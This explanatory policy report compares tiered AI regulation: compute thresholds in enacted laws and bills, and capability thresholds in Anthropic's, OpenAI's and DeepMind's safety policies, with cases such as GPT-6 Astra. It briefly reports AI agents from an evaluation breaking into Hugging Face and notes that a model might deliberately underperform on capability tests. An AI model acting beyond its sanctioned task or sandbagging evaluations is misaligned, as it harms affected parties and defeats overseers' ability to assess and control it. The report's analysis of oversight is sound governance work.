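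On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state protections and let states keep stronger ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

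At the end of November Trahan had not published the full text, so any changes to the three tiers were still unsettled. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the original bill since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

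Also on November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and would give the government emergency powers over dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also let states adopt stronger protections.

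The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would set its training compute threshold in dollars. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system if the computing for its training cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If the operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered. At the same assumed price and speed as before, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, between the European and American thresholds. If computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so the threshold in FLOP will rise without an amendment.

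The bill would require operators to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. Lieu introduced it after AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill applies to systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

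### Proposals with more steps

Several earlier proposals had more tiers for the most powerful models than any of these laws. They would have required permission for powerful models and banned some outright.

In 2024, the consulting company Gladstone AI published an action plan commissioned by the US State Department. Time magazine reported in March that the plan called for a new federal agency that would set two compute thresholds. Developers would need the government's permission to train and release a model above the lower threshold, and training a model above the higher one would be illegal. Gladstone suggested, for example, that the agency could set the higher threshold just above the compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.

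A month later, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would sort AI systems into low, medium, high and extremely high concern, using training compute to define the medium and high tiers and dangerous abilities to define the highest. Developers of high-concern systems would need a permit. Developers of tools with narrow uses, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, could file a short form to be exempted from most of the process, even if the tools used a lot of compute.

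Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed five tiers for AI systems in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Tiers 0 to 3 depend on how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree, while Tier 4 depends on computation.

| Aguirre's tier | What is in it | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
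| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | An approved safety case with guaranteed limits on risk |
| 4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ operations per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

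A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aguirre's plan uses compute mainly as a ceiling, which countries could raise only by international agreement. Below the ceiling, a regulator would have to judge how autonomous or general a system was, which is harder than counting operations. Unlike the American and European thresholds, the plan also limits how fast a finished system can run.

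These proposals resemble the old nuclear rules more than the current AI laws do, because a developer in the upper tiers would need approval before it began, much as a company needs a permit before it builds a reactor. They also go further than the NRC, which requires more evidence for larger reactors but doesn't prohibit a reactor because of its power.

### Anthropic's framework and the aviation analogy

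In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that future AI models, like cars and airplanes, would be very useful but could be lethal if designed badly or misused. He argued that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests during development and before release.

The FAA runs such a system for airplanes, but it sets less demanding requirements for light airplanes than for airliners and lets prototypes fly under experimental certificates.

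In its June 2026 policy proposal, *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends a single class of "covered developers". This class would include companies that develop models needing more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The full set of duties would apply to every company in the class, and none would apply to other companies.

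The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. Meta would have qualified with Llama 3.1 405B alone, because it also spends far more than $1 billion a year on AI. The spending test also covers companies that spend heavily but earn little, which the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act would not cover.

Covered developers would test their models for dangers in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework and certify each year that they had followed it. They would report on their overall risks at least every six months and on critical incidents within 15 days. Their security programs would have to protect the models from both outsiders and employees.

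Each covered developer would also have to start working regularly with an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk reports and the developer's most capable models. It would examine whether the developer's conclusions about risk were sound and publish its own review. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would examine risk conclusions in a similar way, but only for very large developers.

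Some of the work would still vary within the class. A developer would need a new system card, a public report on a model, only if the model was materially more capable than an earlier one in one of the four areas or had materially weaker safeguards. Security would have to match the harm that a theft could cause. A company whose models could do little damage would probably have a short risk report and easy evaluations.

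Even so, a company with $600 million in AI revenue and one model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have the same basic duties as a company a hundred times its size with a model trained on fifty times as much computation. Both would need the same kinds of reports, evaluators and security staff. The framework has one set of duties above a threshold and none below it, with no equivalent of the certification levels in aviation's Part 23.

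Anthropic expects the scope to change because dangerous models may need less computation in the future. It suggests that a threshold based on what models can do might eventually make sense, and it proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year. Like other developers, Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in how legislators write them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The framework offers several options for this authority. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The agency might have to go to court first and could be limited to specific violations, such as a missing report or an independent finding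 of significant risk. The framework does not require a certificate for each model, and under most of these options a developer with its documents and evaluations in order could release a model without waiting for approval.

### Documents, audits and permission

The table shows what each tier requires. "Audit" means a review by someone outside the company. The FRONTIER Act entries follow the July text. In the EU, California and the FRONTIER Act, each higher tier adds requirements to those of the tier below it.

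| Law or proposal and tier | Documents and reports | Outside audit | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model, indicated by 10²³ FLOP | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | No | No |
| EU: systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, evaluations and incident reports | No | No |
| California: frontier developer, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency reports; incidents within 15 days | No | No |
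| California: large frontier developer | Safety framework and risk assessments | No | No |
| New York: large frontier developer, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency reports; incidents within 72 hours | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: large | Safety framework, reports on internal use, registration | Yearly, on compliance | No |
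| FRONTIER Act: very large | Responses to the verifier's findings | At least every six months, on adequacy | No |
| Anthropic's framework: one class, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety framework, system cards and six-monthly risk reports | Regular independent evaluation | No, but an agency might block models |
| Gladstone AI's plan: above the lower threshold | Set by a new agency | Set by a new agency | Yes, and a ban above the higher threshold |
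| Center for AI Policy: high concern | Permit application | Part of the government's review | Yes |

Illinois's law, like the large tier of the FRONTIER Act, requires an outside auditor to check each year whether developers comply. It is the only state law covered here with such a requirement, and the audits won't begin until 2028. Until then, states mainly have to judge developers by the documents they publish, the incidents they report and what employees disclose.

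In California, a large developer must follow any framework it publishes, so a promise to run a particular safety test becomes a legal duty. But a developer with a vague framework has promised little. A compliance audit has the same weakness, because the auditor checks the developer's conduct against a document the developer wrote. An adequacy review addresses this directly, but its value depends on having enough qualified reviewers who are independent of the companies they review. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require an annual report to Congress on whether there are enough such reviewers.

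The enacted laws let developers release models without prior approval. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not change that, because the government would bear the burden of showing an imminent catastrophic risk before it could act, and it might have to act after the model was already in use. An airplane's manufacturer, by contrast, has to show that a design is safe before it enters airline service.

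The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, is the bill closest to a permission system. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before first releasing them and before releasing substantially modified versions. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

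By contrast, President Trump's June 2 executive order provides for voluntary access to models and expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Even Gottheimer's bill allows a developer to release a model if the government misses its deadline, whereas a delay by the FAA does not give a manufacturer a type certificate.

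## How do tiers based on capability work?

Laws based on training compute can put a model in a tier before anyone knows what it can do. Leading AI developers' own safety policies instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the developers test for. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer applies certain safeguards.

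The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and then defines how much of it is too much. A model reaches one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and to use it.

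Testers cannot assess a model by asking volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitute tasks. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes virology problems, probing by experts and attempts to get dangerous DNA past the screening that synthesis companies use. It also describes uplift trials, which measure how much the model's help improves people's plans for acquiring a weapon.

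These results don't add up to a single score that shows whether a model has reached the threshold, so someone has to judge. Anthropic had not confirmed that Opus 4 had reached it but could not rule it out, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards.

### Four sets of thresholds

Anthropic's policy, now in version 3.4, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks.

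OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

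In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It runs early-warning tests designed to trigger before a model reaches one of these levels. The protection it recommends against theft varies by level and is strongest for models that could fully automate AI research.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Each developer that signs must define its own tiers for four kinds of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic has signed, so it needs a tier for cyberattacks even though its policy lacks one. The company says it uses separate documents to deal with legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

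| | Areas covered | Effect of reaching a threshold | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Stronger protection against misuse and theft, and a fuller argument that the risk is low | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
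| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Stronger security, and an internal review of the safety case before release | Internal governance bodies |
| EU Code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | The developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | The developer, under the Commission's supervision |

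The areas overlap a good deal, but the levels don't correspond. A model rated High at OpenAI may not have reached any threshold at Anthropic, and nobody publishes a conversion between the two companies' levels. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by setting one definition of catastrophic failure for every manufacturer.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

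OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, says the company could not rule out Critical abilities after tests over the previous few days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), from September 1, gives the evidence for the final decision. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

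Experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This evidence doesn't quite meet the definition, which requires "many" systems. OpenAI's account describes a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, and the company extrapolated from those three. Given the doubt, it chose the higher tier, which was the safer way to err because the lower tier would have meant weaker safeguards.

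The designation led OpenAI to strengthen its protections for Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the saved copies of the model, and monitoring of the tools it uses. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it made these changes, although some of the delay resulted from the Hugging Face break-in.

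OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests written to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one in twelve still got through, OpenAI also uses separate automated classifiers to look for signs of misuse and applies tighter limits to accounts it considers risky.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3. Most users received a version that refuses advanced hacking work. A small group of testers got access to those abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to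 review the flagged action and continue, but in software that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

Critical is OpenAI's highest level, but the company released Astra within a month of first saying the model might have reached it. The level triggers safeguards but does not prohibit anything. OpenAI's framework now has no cybersecurity level above Astra's, so the company would apparently need to define one to comply with the EU Code, which requires a tier that has not yet been reached.

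### Anthropic's decision on Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce expertise that now limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons. A well-funded team could then use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

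Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. Under the policy, such a model gets at least the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic first used for Opus 4. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls against theft. Anthropic had reached the same finding about the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 5, in July, so Opus 5.5 didn't require new kinds of safeguards or tighter limits on access.

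Crossing CB-2 would have required Anthropic to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect them. At CB-2, Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND. That level is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic does not promise to reach it on its own.

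In June, Anthropic concluded that a more powerful model, Mythos 5, had also reached only CB-1, but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic sells this line of models in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions explains that Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is the same model with a different level of safeguards. When a classifier detects a restricted biology task, it sends the request to Opus 5, which can give an attacker less help, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has no such fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

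Fable 5 and Opus 5 are therefore in the same tier for biological weapons but have different safeguards. gentic.news, which covers the AI industry, sees this kind of gap as a structural flaw. It argues that a threshold at the far end of a scale makes evaluators more likely to conclude that it has not been crossed, because the evidence has to show the complete ability. It suggests intermediate warning levels. The proposal is reasonable because Anthropic already treats Fable 5 as if there were a step between CB-1 and CB-2, and a published step would let outsiders check whether the safeguards match it.

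### Finding out in time

Unlike training compute, a dangerous ability can be measured only once a model at least partly exists. The Critical level calls for safeguards during development, but OpenAI realized that Astra might be Critical only when the model was far enough along to test, after some of that development had already happened.

Supporters of capability tiers answer that developers can test as they go. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for full testing whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more operations, so doubling both the number of operations and the efficiency of training would be a fourfold increase. Developers can also forecast when they will reach the next tier, and the EU Code calls for such estimates. They can use training compute as a first filter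 for which models to test.

Forecasts of a model's capabilities are imprecise. Anthropic's first policy required a safety buffer large enough that a model passing its tests would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise number.

### When a failed test proves little

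A model that passes a test has the ability being tested, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. If a model solves a hard problem on 5 percent of its attempts, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. An attacker who can try 50 times and recognize a right answer has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full capabilities, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, and began tracking such gaps.

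Tests can also become too easy to show how far a model is from a threshold. When a model gets nearly everything right, the developer has to rely more on opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like." To avoid depending on those assessments alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process behind it was "breaking down".

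The best response to weak tests is to require more safeguards unless the developer can rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, when it could not rule that out. Weak tests are less dangerous under this approach because an inconclusive result leads to more safeguards, but a biologist with a harmless question may get a weaker model's answer. The approach also works only if the developer is willing to call a result inconclusive, and Anthropic ultimately was not willing to do so for Mythos 5 and CB-2.

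One clear advantage of capability tiers over compute thresholds is that a developer can move a model to a lower tier by making it less dangerous. *Claude Opus 5*, a post on thezvi, attributes that model's weaker performance at hacking partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. Under a compute threshold, that decision would not move the model to a lower tier.

### Who judges, and by what definition?

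At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. An outside review is mandatory only if the trust requests one, or if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's public version omits important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

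All of these people except the outside reviewers have some responsibility to the company whose product they are judging. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, welcomes the new risk reports but finds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic agrees that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are good enough, but defends the present arrangement on the grounds that this is not yet an established practice. The FAA also relies on manufacturers' evidence, but it judges that evidence itself.

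Developers can also change the definitions. Until May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 was defined by a model's ability to assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The test is now whether the model could stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification. It took effect two weeks before the company announced that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. Helping a team is a lower bar than replacing its top specialist, so Mythos 5 might have been harder to place below CB-2 under the old wording, though the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the definition to suit the model.

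Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computation and training efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, two years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic clarified that AI tools could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed it by as much.

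Companies need to revise some capability thresholds as they learn more. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the company later concluded that the ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify them. Keeping a bad threshold for the sake of consistency would waste effort on the wrong models. Anthropic's board must approve each change, and the company publishes it.

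The consequences of reaching a tier have changed along with the definitions. Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model only if it was well short of the next threshold or had the required safeguards. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong case for its safety only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasons that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave promises in its policy that it won't fulfil, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A tier without fixed duties is still useful as a warning, but the public can no longer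 use it to predict what will happen when a model reaches it.

### The June directive

On June 12, 2026, the US government restricted a model without any published tier. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Commerce Department used its export powers to forbid Anthropic to let foreign nationals use Fable 5, because of concern about the model's hacking abilities. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. By late July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again described Fable 5 as a general-access model.

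Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so its tiers would not have predicted this. No government tier existed either, and the testing program in President Trump's June 2 order was voluntary.

Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI safety, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". He accepts that the decision may have been justified, depending on how serious the vulnerability behind it was, but he objects that the government seemed to be caught by surprise, used powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a wider pattern in which the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

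A government may have good reason to act without a tier, because it has secret information about a threat or because a new danger doesn't fit any definition written in advance. It can also overrule a developer, which no company policy can do. But a developer that doesn't know the criteria can't test its model against them before release or tell which safeguards would be enough, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats competing models alike.

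ARI proposes keeping published thresholds and adding a limited emergency power. Developers would state the test results at which they must act, and a federal regulator would set minimum standards, which could never permit a smaller margin of safety than before. A senior official could halt a model that the regulator had not anticipated in its standards, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court could uphold the order only if there were substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable 5 on June 12, but by June 15 it would have had to start defending its reasons before a judge.

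## Does training compute measure danger as well as seats or reactor power do?

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, unlike the result of a capability test. A regulator also needs to know whether a measure tracks the size of the harm, whether it will still do so as technology changes, whether outsiders can check it, and whether a company can lower it without lowering the danger. Passenger seats and thermal power do well on most of these criteria.

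### Seats and megawatts

If an airplane with nine passenger seats crashes, it can kill at most nine passengers, plus the crew and anyone it hits. A new engine or flight computer won't change that limit. The number of seats doesn't indicate how likely a crash is, so the FAA needs other rules to address that risk.

The manufacturer knows the number of seats when it designs the cabin, and anyone who walks through can count them. The manufacturer could leave seats out to qualify for a lower level, as a union warned the FAA, but the plane would then carry fewer people, so a crash could do less harm.

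A reactor's thermal power limits the possible harm less strictly than an aircraft's seat count does. It largely determines decay heat and the buildup of fission products, but not how violent a power surge like the one at SL-1 can be. The physics of decay heat applies equally to reactors that nobody has designed yet. An applicant states the power before construction, instruments measure it in operation, and inspectors can read the records. An owner who accepts a lower power limit to avoid a stricter rule has to run the reactor at lower power, so fission products build up more slowly.

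### From operations to harm

Training compute affects harm only indirectly, through three steps that Heim and Koessler describe. More compute generally lowers a model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the real data, in regular patterns that researchers call "scaling laws". A model with lower loss is usually more capable. A more capable model can usually do more damage if someone misuses it or it malfunctions, and more people will rely on it.

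Training compute is only loosely linked to a model's capabilities, and those capabilities are only loosely linked to the damage it could do. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although further scaling reversed some of those results. Capabilities can also seem to jump while loss improves gradually, partly because many tests give credit only for an exactly right answer. The damage also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with an attack.

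Suppose that each link had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and that each stage affected only the next. The correlation between compute and harm would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in harm. Nobody has measured the real correlations, but the example shows how compute can be a poor proxy for harm even if all three links are fairly strong.

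Safeguards and access also affect how dangerous a model is. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Hooker (2024) imagines two models that used the same number of operations, only one of which had safety training. A compute threshold puts both in the same tier, although one is much less dangerous. It can't separate Anthropic's Fable from Mythos either, since they are the same model with different safeguards. Similarly, the NRC dropped its 10-megawatt threshold because a reactor's power doesn't reflect the barriers that keep radioactive material in.

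### The case for an early filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute, though it is crude, because a regulator has to pick out a few models for closer examination, preferably before training starts, and the better measures can't do that. Capability tests come too late, companies can choose which ones to run, and a model might deliberately do badly on them. Effective compute, which adjusts for better training methods, would follow capability more closely, but researchers haven't agreed how to measure it, so Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now.

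Training with more compute also costs more. A threshold set at the right level therefore exempts most universities and start-ups, which can't afford to reach it, without the need for a separate rule.

Heim and Koessler compare the threshold to screening rules in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before doing a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms assess systemic risks if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A screening rule can be wrong about individual cases, as long as a more accurate examination follows. Heim and Koessler would therefore let a company drop its precautions if tests showed that its model was not dangerous. They also think most AI rules, such as those on discrimination, copyright and liability, shouldn't depend on compute.

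Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute is promising but unproven. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that there is no universally agreed way to measure a model's compute, and that companies don't necessarily disclose or even track the exact amount. Heim and Koessler concede that no standard method exists, but they argue that the details matter little when the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 30 percent equals a little over two months of growth. An error of that size is acceptable for a filter, but regulators don't have to allow for one when they measure a reactor's power or count an airplane's seats.

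Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, also argues that new dangers would probably appear first in the language models trained with the most compute, because those had consistently been the most advanced. This argument holds as long as the models with the most compute are the most capable at any given time, even if 10²⁶ operations has no permanent connection to any particular danger.

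Training compute has become a less reliable way to rank models by capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research organization Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, and that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little. A regulator watching only the largest training runs could still catch many new dangers early, but would have less reason to assume that one of those runs had produced the most capable model.

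### Hooker's case against

Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and performance is changing too quickly for a fixed threshold. She tracked models with at most 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard of openly available models. Within two years, their best daily scores rose from an average of 38.6 percent to 77.2 percent. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. She attributes these gains partly to cleaner data, training on instructions and the use of outside tools.

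These examples show that a model's size is a poor guide to its performance, but they are weaker evidence about training compute, because they compare parameters and the laws' thresholds are in operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 22 times as much text as a 176-billion-parameter one takes about the same amount of compute, so a small model that beats a large one may have used just as much.

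Her complaint about the numbers is stronger. She found no explanation in the policies she examined for setting the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. When she wrote in 2024, no model in use was known to have reached 10²⁶, so the American threshold did nothing about models people were already using. Heim and Koessler answer that models beyond the current frontier are the most important to cover, because they may have dangerous abilities nobody has seen before.

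The two sides agree that compute alone should not decide which safeguards a model needs. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to catch a fixed percentile of each year's models, combined with an index of several other measures. A percentile would not go out of date as a fixed number does, but it would catch the same share of models whether none or most of that year's models were dangerous.

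One of her objections now seems out of date, and another has become stronger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and the compute in such runs has grown about fivefold a year. The American threshold, which once covered no models, probably now covers some and may soon cover many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028 and 165 would exceed the EU's 10²⁵, with the number growing faster each year. Examining that many models closely would take far more staff than examining a handful.

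### How fast the required compute falls

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so the abilities a fixed threshold was meant to identify become available below it, even as more models pass it. Researchers call this gain in efficiency algorithmic progress, although better data accounts for part of it.

The best-known estimate of how fast language models' compute needs have fallen comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, which most people round to three.

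Several newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then used the equation

*S* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *S* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute in FLOP, *k* is how strongly capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the training method. To estimate *k*, they compared models within each of three Llama families, because Meta had used the same methods and data throughout a family. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of

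e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The factor is very sensitive to *k*. It is about 4 with the value from Llama 2 alone and about 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. Allowing for statistical error as well, Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of several levels of capability, the paper plots the models that reached that level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and measures how quickly the compute required fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The paper's estimate for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

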